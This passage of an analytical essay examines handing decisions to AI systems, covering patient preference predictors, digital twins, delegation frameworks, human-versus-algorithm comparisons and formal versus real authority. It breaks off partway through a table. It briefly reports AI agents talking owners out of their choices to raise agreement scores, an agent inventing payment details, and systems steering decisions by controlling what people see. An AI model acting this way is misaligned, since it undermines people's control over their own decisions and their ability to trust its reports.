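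The same problem affects the first predictor built with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing and retirement. It trained one model on demographic data, another on data that health records would probably contain, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's resuscitation preferences more accurately than their partners did, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time. The comparison with partners is useful because the models and the partners were predicting for the same sample. But the accuracy figure means little without knowing how the participants' answers were split. If seven in ten gave the same answer, always predicting that answer would have done about as well as the best model.

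### Predicting from the patient's own words

A predictor could instead learn from the patient's own data. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) start with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. They propose further training a language model on material such as her emails, health records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what she would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would give her family. They had not built such a model, and their evidence that it would work came from other fields, such as predicting film ratings.

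Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to personalized patient preference predictors (P4s), models trained on a patient's records to predict her choices. If the records contain evidence about the decision, Marchegiani argues, her family should read it directly, with its date and context, since training discards the difference between a joke and a considered statement. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and still sound like her. Marchegiani would rather use AI to search the records and show relatives the patient's own words, sorted into those for and against a treatment.

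In their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and his co-authors point out that a model can also give reasons. They borrow an example in which a predictor cites a 1990 email where a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. The example rather helps Marchegiani's case, because a search would have found the same email and shown it in full.

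Her dilemma is also too strict because a person's pattern of choices can reveal a preference that no single statement expresses. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a test that used 20 of each person's choices about who should receive a kidney to predict that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted separately to each person reached 82.4 per cent accuracy, or 76.1 per cent in a version that allowed for indecision. Language models given the same 20 examples in their prompts improved little or not at all. These results support collecting a person's choices on the actual question in advance, but not relying on a language model to infer them from her old emails.

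No test can fully establish how accurate such predictors are. A patient who never recovers cannot say whether the prediction was right, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Earp and his co-authors accept this. They recommend comparing predictors with surrogates on hypothetical cases and, where possible, also testing them with patients whom doctors expect to lose capacity soon.

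### Would an accurate prediction respect the patient?

Some critics would object to the original predictor even if it were always right. They think respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding on grounds she would have accepted as her own, and they don't count what other women her age want as one of those grounds. The personalised version partly meets this objection because it uses things she said and did. Critics also complain that a machine cannot appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If a son remembers that his father wanted no ventilator, doctors will listen even if the son never understood why. That seems right, but it doesn't justify predictions based on demographics. A son who argued that his father should die because most men his age would want to would face the same objection as the machine.

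A patient may also care how others reach the decision. She may want her husband to decide even if he is likely to get it wrong, or she may not want anyone to read her messages. Earp and colleagues propose letting people choose in advance whether to have a predictor and which data it may use. They cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want.

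*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a predictor to estimate which treatment a patient would want. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Some surrogates worried that hospitals might use predictors to refuse expensive care. A common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, whatever the patient would have preferred. A hospital that introduces a predictor will therefore need a rule for when the patient and her family disagree about using it.

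### Digital twins

Outside medicine, researchers can ask living people whether a prediction was right. Many now build "digital twins", language models given information about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from the best-known experiment, by Joon Sung Park's team in 2024. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, twins scored 0.74 with only demographic facts, 0.83 with an interview, and 0.86 with both an interview and survey answers. On economic games, the score was 0.66.

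These scores are relative to people's own consistency, since nobody gives exactly the same answers twice. If a woman repeats 80 per cent of her answers two weeks later, a twin with a score of 0.86 matches about 69 per cent of her answers (0.86 × 0.80). In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from another large survey, Twin-2K-500, predicted 71.7 per cent of answers correctly. That was about 87.7 per cent of the accuracy people achieved by answering the questions again themselves.

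Much of this success may come from predicting what people of a certain kind usually say. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's on the response scale. Twins with rich personal data scored 0.748, twins with only demographic data scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629, so the additional personal data added almost nothing. Correlation is a stricter test because it shows whether twins predict who will score higher than whom. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 preregistered studies in which the correlation between twins and their humans averaged about 0.2, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

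Digital twins are better at predicting how groups behave than how individuals do. *Answering the persona* cites work in which twins reproduced average human effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. With data from the European Social Survey, models' accuracy on group results was not associated with their accuracy on individual ones. A company may be able to use twins to predict how customers in general will react to a price, but that success is not evidence that any one twin can shop for its customer.

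The errors probably affect unusual people most. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires as particular individuals would, and found that they often achieved a low average error by staying near the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. It is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to show this for people at the extremes, who have the most to lose from a twin that treats them as typical.

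### Agreeing with the decision and agreeing with the reasons

An adviser may reach the decision a person wants for reasons she rejects. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how much people care about agreeing with an adviser's decision and how much they care about agreeing with its reasons. They gave 121 adults in the United States and Britain a values questionnaire and used the results to build three AI advisers for each participant.

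One of the eight dilemmas was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the adviser with both decision and reasoning alignment recommended the party because going would show care. The adviser with only decision alignment also recommended the party, but because going would improve her reputation. The adviser with only reasoning alignment recommended staying at home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending oneself.

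When participants chose an adviser to consult, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that shared only their decision 29 per cent. They may have wanted a second opinion from an adviser with similar values, though the experiment cannot confirm this. Participants then considered letting an adviser act for them in new tasks, such as answering an apology, donating to charity or screening job candidates. Those willing to do so chose the three advisers almost equally often, so neither shared reasons nor shared decisions reliably affected their choice.

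Participants declined all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one, 27 per cent of choices about letting one draft a message, and 38 per cent of choices about letting one act. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the tasks cannot explain the difference between 12 and 38 per cent. However, all the choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues inferred the "right" decision from the questionnaire without asking participants what they would do. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people treat advice and action differently than it does about which adviser they would hire.

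### Agents that buy, negotiate or vote

A personal agent that acts for its owner needs to learn what she wants and get her permission. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2025) reports a trial in Singapore of an agent that people could train to speak for them at the end of life. Fifteen people aged 40 or over entered their values and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they said whether they would want resuscitation, saw the agent's recommendation, and gave feedback for the agent to use in the next round.

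Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent), but in nine of these they had first chosen the opposite and accepted the agent's recommendation afterwards. Only 56 recommendations (75 per cent) matched the participant's first choice. The paper's table of choices shows that giving every participant the majority's answer in each scenario would have matched 53. That rule uses answers known only after the trial, and a difference of three means little with 15 people, but the trial gives no good evidence that the agent could distinguish one participant's preferences from another's.

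The nine changes of mind may be the most important result. The agent's explanation may have helped people see what they really wanted, as Sim and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a mirror, or it may have talked them out of their own view. Persuading its owner raises an agent's agreement score in either case, much as hasty approvals can make a coding agent look better than it is.

The trial used imaginary illnesses, so nobody's treatment depended on it. Agents that buy, negotiate or vote raise the same two questions, but their owners differ in how easily they can discover a mistake. Someone whose agent buys the wrong coffee will notice and can correct it before the next order. A person whose agent negotiates the sale of her car doesn't see what price it could have got, and she may never learn that it gave up something she cared about, such as a quick sale. Where the agent has no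 evidence about her, it will act on the model's defaults. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that these defaults include values that users did not choose, which come from training and from companies' design decisions.

Voting is the hardest of the three to check, because a secret ballot gives the owner no feedback, and good results for the group can hide bad ones for individuals. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people support candidate A and 400 support B. If their agents cast 600 votes for A and 400 for B, but which agents vote for which candidate is random, the totals are correct, but only about 520 people get the vote they wanted (60 per cent of 600 plus 40 per cent of 400). If every agent votes for A, 600 people get the vote they wanted, but B receives no votes.

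### Can a prediction of consent count as consent?

Suppose a shop can predict with 99 per cent accuracy that a customer would agree to buy a coat. It is still not entitled to charge her card without her consent. Consent is something a person does, and she can ask questions first, attach conditions or change her mind. The shop can ask her whether she wants the coat, and its prediction is only evidence of how she would respond.

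The argument for predicted consent is strongest in medicine, because an unconscious patient cannot say what she wants. Someone has to decide for her, and a surrogate who ignores a good prediction may consent to a treatment she would have refused. The surrogate therefore has a reason to consider the prediction, but the authority to decide still comes from the law or from having been appointed by the patient. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* goes further and argues that the legitimacy of a surrogate's decision does not depend mainly on how accurately anyone predicts the patient's presumed preference.

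A patient who said while competent that doctors should follow a predictor has actually consented to its use, and the prediction only fills in the details. Without such permission, Earp and colleagues list four possibilities: ask the surrogate for permission, use only public information about the patient, go ahead anyway, or do without the predictor. They don't choose among these, but they say that the first users should follow existing law and ethics. Asking the predictor whether the patient would have agreed to its use would not help, because doctors could trust the answer only if they already trusted the predictor. Park and colleagues' results also suggest that a person might not let a system act for her even if it predicts her values accurately.

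### Checks before letting such a system act

A user can run most of these checks herself, using a few dozen past or hypothetical decisions of the kind she wants to hand over.

1. Write down her own choice before she sees the system's, and count only matches with that first answer.
2. Compare its score with what it would get by always giving the most common answer, and with a version that knows only her age, sex and similar facts. If the full system is no better, it has not learned anything useful about her.
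3. Look separately at the decisions where she differs from most people.
4. Answer some of the questions again after two weeks. If she agrees with herself only 80 per cent of the time, a system cannot be expected to do much better, and she should keep the decisions on which she wavers.
5. Ask for the dated statement or past choice behind each prediction, and have the system hand the decision back when it has none.
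6. Give separate permission for advising, drafting and acting, with a spending limit or a list of permitted acts, and state which of her records it may read.
7. If the system is to act when she can no longer object, name a person who may overrule it, tell that person what she wants, and repeat the test whenever her health or her views change.

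## Deciding which decisions to hand over, and how far

Even a system that measures the right thing may do worse than the people it would replace, or do better on average but cause more harm when it fails. An institution can decide whether to hand over a decision in five steps:

1. Test the system and the people who decide now on the same cases.
2. Describe the decision: how serious, uncertain, checkable, reversible, dependent on context and subjective it is.
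3. Estimate what each case costs under either arrangement, including the cost of errors.
4. Choose how much authority to give the system, separately for collecting information, analysing it, deciding and acting.
5. Ask whether a person should decide even if the system would do it better.

The question about keeping a person comes last because the earlier steps show what that would cost and who would pay.

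### Comparing the system with the people who decide now

A system that wrongly accuses one claimant in twenty may be acceptable if officers do the same at least as often. To compare them, an agency can take closed cases whose true answers it has established from better evidence, and give them to both the system and officers with their usual workload. It should do this before it installs the system, because once officers have seen the system's scores, their decisions no longer show how they would judge without them.

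Researchers have compared statistical predictions with human judgement for a century. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable fact. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports the results. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. The psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted that a man would keep to the terms of his parole, and 30 and 51 per cent of the time when they predicted a violation. The points system was right 86 per cent of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to the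 terms and 51 per cent of the time when it predicted a violation. It also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed this and other studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He concluded that statistical rules never predict worse than experts when both have the same information and there are only a few possible answers. Later reviews mostly support this. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that fixed rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and people in 6 to 16 per cent. People did relatively worse when the information included interviews. However, the advantage of rules can be small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*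 cites a review of several fields that put it at 0.12 standard deviations.

Recht argues that the rules win almost by definition, because researchers score both sides on their average success. Group people by their recorded data, x. Let n_x be the number of people in a group, N the total number of people, and q_x the share of the group with the outcome in question, such as having lied. Let S(p, y) be the score for predicting p when the outcome is y. The average score is then

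Σ_x (n_x / N) · [q_x · S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) · S(p_x, 0)].

Each group has its own term, so the best prediction for a group depends only on q_x, a statistic. Suppose 100 claimants have identical records and 30 of them lied. A rule that calls them all honest is right 70 times. An officer who accuses 30 of them on instinct alone is right 58 times on average, because she clears 49 honest people and catches 9 liars.

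The officer can beat the rule only if she knows something that isn't in the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that people notice such things but wanted to count how often they were right when they said a case was different.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* for bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared misconduct among the people each judge released with an estimate of what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the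 judges. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The rest did better, apparently because they considered relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. An agency that lets its officers overrule a system should therefore count each officer's successes and failures, since an average would hide the few who do better than the system.

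### Adding a person to the system

Many institutions hope to avoid choosing between people and the system by having them decide together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much the second result depended on which of the two was better. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it.

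Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the shortfall is less certain than the gain. The shortfall may also be slightly exaggerated, because picking the higher scorer in each experiment favours whichever got lucky. The experiments varied greatly, and they probably tested older models than an institution would buy today, since the team included only peer-reviewed papers.

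On this evidence, when a system makes better decisions than an officer, having her approve its output will usually give better decisions than the officer alone but worse ones than the system alone. Dividing the work between them looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although these comparisons cannot show that the division caused the difference.

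*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. A tool can predict better than judges and still achieve little if they ignore it. An agency therefore needs to measure the performance of the system alone, its officers alone, and its officers using the system, because none of these results can be inferred from the other two.

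### Six characteristics that affect the risk

A test on past cases shows how often a system is wrong, but not the consequences of its errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics to consider when handing a task to an AI agent or a person, six of which bear most directly on risk.

**Criticality** is how much harm a failure would do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that suggests a dinner recipe and then offers to adjust its owner's blood-pressure medication. Adjusting the medication is more critical because a bad dose could put her in hospital, while a bad recipe would only spoil a meal.

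**Uncertainty** covers ambiguous information, a changing environment and doubt about whether the task will succeed. Wheeler and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent ran a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Newer agents may do better, but customers will find new ways to bargain. Uncertainty can also grow unnoticed. Recht warns that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years.

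**Verifiability** is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but checking open-ended research takes skilled people a long time. Bail decisions can be only partly checked. If a court releases someone dangerous, a new arrest may reveal the mistake, but if it detains someone harmless, the records won't show it.

**Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects of a decision. Tomašev and colleagues contrast sending an email with drafting one, and deleting a database with flagging an entry in it. In the benefits office, flagging a claim is reversible, but stopping a payment is only partly so. The agency can pay the arrears a month later, but this will not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

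**Contextuality** is how much background information the task requires and how sensitive that information is. The best bail judges did better than the algorithm because they used such information. Giving the algorithm defendants' drug treatment records might remove the judges' advantage, but it would also expose those private records to more people and systems.

**Subjectivity** is how much success depends on someone's preferences. A logo the client dislikes is a failure even if designers admire it. An agent can still produce drafts, but the client has to choose among them and explain what she wants changed.

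Combining these characteristics into a single score would be misleading, because one can compensate for another. A critical task may be safe to hand over if someone can check every result before it takes effect, as with software that is formally proved correct. The most dangerous tasks are critical, hard to check and irreversible, since the institution learns about its errors late and cannot repair them. Stopping someone's income because a score suggests she lied comes close to this. Tomašev and colleagues add that closely monitoring an AI agent on high-stakes work can cost more than having a person do it.

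### Working out the cost

The running cost of a system should therefore include monitoring. Let e be the error rate, c the average cost of an error and k the running cost per case, with s for the system and h for the humans who decide now. Handing over the decision is cheaper if

e_s·c_s + k_s < e_h·c_h + k_h.

Suppose an autonomous benefits system makes errors in 5 per cent of cases, each error costs £600, and the system costs £2 a case to run. Officers make errors in 8 per cent of cases, each of their errors costs £200, and they cost £20 a case. The total cost per case is 0.05 × £600 + £2 = £32 for the system and 0.08 × £200 + £20 = £36 for the officers. The officers become cheaper if the system's errors cost more than (£36 − £2) / 0.05 = £680 each.

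The £4 saving per case combines an £18 cut in running costs with a £14 rise in error costs, which go up even though the system makes fewer errors. The agency keeps the £18, while claimants who wrongly lose their income may bear much of the £14. An agency that looked only at its own budget would compare running costs of £2 and £20 a case and hand over the decision however much harm the errors did. Robodebt shifted costs onto benefit recipients in much the same way.

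Small changes in the error rate can also change which option is cheaper. If each system error costs £600, the officers are cheaper once the system's error rate passes about 5.7 per cent. If a test on 400 cases found a rate of 5 per cent, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, which is too wide to show which is cheaper. Reducing the margin to two-thirds of a point would take about 4,300 cases. An agency that cannot test that many should require a larger expected saving.

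Averages may also hide a better arrangement. Suppose the same agency divides its claims by whether the claimant's income is steady or irregular:

| Claims | Share of cases | System's error rate | Officers' error rate | System's cost per case | Officers' cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 80% | 2% | 7% | £14 | £34 |
| Irregular income | 20% | 17% | 12% | £104 | £44 |
| All claims | 100% | 5% | 8% | £32 | £36 |

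If the system takes the steady claims and the officers take the irregular ones, the average cost falls to £20 (80 per cent of £14 plus 20 per cent of £44). This depends on the agency sorting claims reliably in advance, and on officers not becoming slower or less accurate when they see only difficult cases. But the example shows why an institution should apply the rule to each kind of case before applying it to the whole caseload.

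### Why a system's errors may cost more

The example assumes that a system's error costs three times as much as an officer's. One reason this can happen is that software applies a mistaken rule to every case, so the people affected may all appeal in the same month.

Errors can also spread when other systems use the output. For instance, a false fraud record might affect a claimant's housing application. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar danger when AI agents pass tasks along a chain. If each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through many agents before anyone questions it.

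People may not notice an autonomous system's errors. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a collection of expert opinions, Neil Davies says that in large autonomous systems "mistakes get buried and failures aren't shared". The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more decisions need correcting. If a faulty update causes 20 wrong decisions a day, an agency will have 200 cases to repair if it finds the fault after 10 days, and 6,000 after 300 days.

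Errors can also be easier to correct when a system repeats them. Once someone finds the fault, the agency can correct one rule and search for every case it affected, whereas the scattered mistakes of sixty officers may never be found. The agency should therefore estimate how much harm its own system's errors would do and how hard they would be to correct, including how long it would take to notice them.

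In the same collection, the computer scientist Raymond Perrault argues that human control matters more when an AI system is more likely to be wrong and when the consequences are worse. This is reasonable advice if people would do less damage than the system would, but if they would make the same mistakes more often, high stakes are a reason to use the system.

### Degrees of authority

An institution can hand over part of a decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, and their report is the source of a ten-level scale that engineers still use. In its usual condensed form, the levels are:

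1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
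10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to underestimate. If an officer is ill for a week, a level 5 system stops no payments, while a level 6 system stops every payment it has marked. An institution should therefore ask what the system will do if the person does nothing.

A single level is too crude for most real systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. Two benefits agencies could use the same software as follows, with the approximate level in brackets:

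| Function | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetches pay records every night and keeps a log that officers can request (8) | The same (8) |
| Analysing it | Scores every claim and shows officers the score (7) | The same (7) |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends paying or suspending (4) | Selects suspension unless an officer objects within five days (6) |
| Carrying it out | Stops the payment if an officer approves (5) | Stops the payment, then informs the officer (7) |

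Both agencies could truthfully say that they use AI to help officers find fraud. The second has handed over much more, although its software and error rate may be identical to the first's. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging such designs mainly by how they affect the people involved, including their workload, awareness of what is happening, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of errors are secondary criteria.

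Newer scales describe AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role. An operator directs everything the agent does, and a collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent asks an approver only about risky steps or failures, and an observer can only watch the agent and switch it off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

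*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales and shows that their labels are not standard. On one scale, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", where the AI helps only when a person calls on it. On another, level 3 is "user as a consultant", where the agent takes the initiative and asks the user for advice. A contract that promises a "consultant-level agent" could therefore mean either. It is safer to list which actions the agent may take without approval, which it must ask about, and what happens if nobody answers.

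The six characteristics help set these permissions. An agent can reasonably act first and report afterwards when its work is easy to check and undo, such as sorting files in a folder with a backup. It should need approval before taking irreversible steps, unless waiting would do serious harm. Different outcomes of the same decision can also have different permissions. A benefits system might pay low-risk claims automatically but only recommend suspensions, because a mistaken payment and a mistaken suspension do different kinds of harm. A separate test is needed to tell whether the officer who approves suspensions has real or only formal authority.

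### Should some decisions stay human whatever the accuracy?

Some people would reserve certain decisions for humans even if a system did better on every test. On this view, someone who may lose her liberty or income deserves reasons, the possibility of mercy, and a person who answers for the decision. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes the belief that human decisions are morally superior to and more legitimate than those made by rules and algorithms. It also gives a more practical reason for human control, which is that someone should be able to override a rule when the data are wrong or the case is unusual.

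One objection to this principle is that it protects worse decisions. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found that fixed rules were almost always at least as accurate as human judgement. In the bail study, the judges' discretion led to more misconduct by the defendants they released. A court could have used the algorithm to prevent some of that misconduct, or perhaps to release more people without increasing it. Reserving the decision for judges therefore harms people, although nobody can identify which ones.

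The demand for reasons is a good objection to opaque systems but not to automation in general. A prisoner could check Burgess's points on a single sheet of paper. A judge can explain her decision too, but her explanation may leave out what influenced her. In the bail study, the less accurate judges released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

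Mercy is a stronger argument because it isn't a prediction. If a judge shortens a man's sentence because he is dying, a more accurate estimate of his risk of reoffending would not show that she was wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may consider deterrence and retribution as well as risk. Evidence about predictive accuracy cannot show whether a judge weighed these things properly. Recht accepts Meehl's results but defends the discretion of doctors and judges because they often consider benefits that no statistical evaluation records.

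But someone given the power to be merciful can usually use it to be harsh too. The bail judges rejected 54 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, some of them perhaps out of mercy. They also rejected 12 per cent of those to release low-risk defendants, which cannot have been merciful to the defendants. A court that wants to protect mercy could let judges be more lenient than the algorithm at their discretion, but require strong evidence before they are harsher. This would still put the public at some risk if judges were lenient to the wrong people.

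A system cannot answer for a decision, because nobody can question it about its conscience or dismiss it for misconduct. An official can answer for choosing the system and keeping it in use, but responsibility gaps can still arise if no one had enough control to deserve the blame. Having a person sign each decision does not help if she cannot influence it.

The argument for reserving a decision for a person is therefore strongest when the decision is mainly about what someone deserves, as in a pardon or a sentence, and weakest when it depends on a fact someone can check, such as whether a declared income matches a payslip. Many decisions involve both. A court can use a system to estimate risk and let a judge decide what should follow, and a benefits agency can let software calculate a debt while an officer decides whether to collect it from someone in distress.

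### What people say they would keep

In a 2026 survey, Wheeler and colleagues gave 289 American adults who had used AI nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and asked how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The answer was "none" in 16 per cent of cases and "the entire amount" in 15 per cent. Mental health and emotional support had the largest share of "none", at 31.8 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for travel and 9.7 per cent for learning. Communication had the largest share of "the entire amount", at 25.3 per cent. Personal finance divided people, with "none" making up 18.7 per cent of answers and "the entire amount" 17 per cent.

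Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. But people explicitly asked for review, approval or the power to override in only 8.8 per cent of the written answers. In 66.2 per cent, they asked for help or collaboration, which may imply that a human makes the decision but doesn't show that people would insist on it.

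Software developers have more experience of working with agents. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,535 written responses from 448 Microsoft developers about what they did and did not want AI to do. In 74 per cent of the responses, developers would accept AI work only if they approved it before it took effect, or they set stricter limits. In another 10 per cent, they would let AI decide while they kept a veto, and in 16 per cent they accepted full automation. Developers were most protective of a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication, followed by design and planning, where some feared that a mistake would derail a whole project. They were most willing to give AI autonomy in testing and other quality checks. Microsoft strongly favours AI, so developers elsewhere may be more cautious.

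These preferences are weak evidence of what is safe to delegate. In the Microsoft survey, developers gave AI less autonomy on tasks they identified with and enjoyed, but a task's importance made no clear difference after controlling for the type of work. In the American survey, trust in the AI and expected savings predicted how much of a task respondents would hand over, but the task's effect on other people's well-being did not. Enjoying a task is a good reason to keep it, but an employer can't infer from that whether the person or the AI would do it better.

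What people accept in a survey may also differ from what they do under pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) draws this distinction in its study of how much autonomy developers grant coding agents in practice. Pressure might have this effect on mentally demanding tasks. In the Microsoft survey, developers were more willing to let AI decide without their approval on such tasks, and those may be the decisions they would find hardest to check afterwards.

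## Testing whether the person or the system is deciding

The officer who approves suspensions has formal authority, because no payment stops without her approval. But if she would also have approved the opposite recommendation, the system decided the case and she had no real authority over it. Nobody can see this in a single file, because the system makes only one recommendation per case. Researchers can estimate how often this happens across many files by changing what the system recommends and recording whether people's decisions change too.

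### How information becomes authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole set out the distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which is about bosses and subordinates. A boss has to choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous, and finding out which are good takes effort. If her subordinate has made the effort and she hasn't, she does better to approve his proposal than to pick a project blindly, as long as their interests are similar enough. He has then chosen the project, even though she keeps the right to refuse it.

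Let E be the probability that the boss learns enough to choose for herself, and e the probability that the subordinate does. Let B be the value to her of her best project, and α the probability that his favourite project is also hers. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The principal makes her own choice with probability E. With probability (1 − E)·e, she knows too little to choose, the agent knows enough, and she approves what he proposes. This second probability is the agent's real authority.

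The same arithmetic applies to the benefits office. The software always returns a recommendation, so e is 1. Suppose the officer investigates one case in ten closely enough to form her own view. The system then has real authority over the other 90 per cent. If its recommendations match what she would have decided with full information in 95 per cent of cases, 4.5 per cent of all cases get a different outcome from the one she would have chosen. If they match in only 60 per cent, that share rises to 36 per cent. Approving without looking may be reasonable at 95 per cent and is reckless at 60, but she can't tell which rate applies unless she investigates some cases.

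In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who often overrules her subordinate discourages him from finding things out, so she may gain by leaving him alone. This part of their analysis doesn't apply to software, because overruling it doesn't make it gather less information. In the benefits office, the officer is the one likely to make less effort.

A system can also gain real authority by controlling what people see. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who chooses from an AI-generated shortlist. She decides whom to hire but never considers the applicants the system left out. *AI as Strategist*, which models decisions in organisations mathematically, concludes that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is better, because people follow it anyway. It assumes that AI has less credibility on questions of judgement than on questions that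 data can settle.

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system. Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that the reviewer also needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. An agency can check its rules for permission and its timesheets for time, but independence is harder to establish because reviewers may not know what shaped their views.

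### An AI agent with randomly chosen preferences

When experts use AI agents to write code and run calculations, people usually assume that the experts still make the decisions that matter. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption in a randomised trial. The company's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gives the full results. The researchers recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference (estimating from data what effect something had).

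Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran an advisory programme for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the programme or end it. The analysis involved four decisions on which competent analysts could disagree, followed by the recommendation itself. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

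| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
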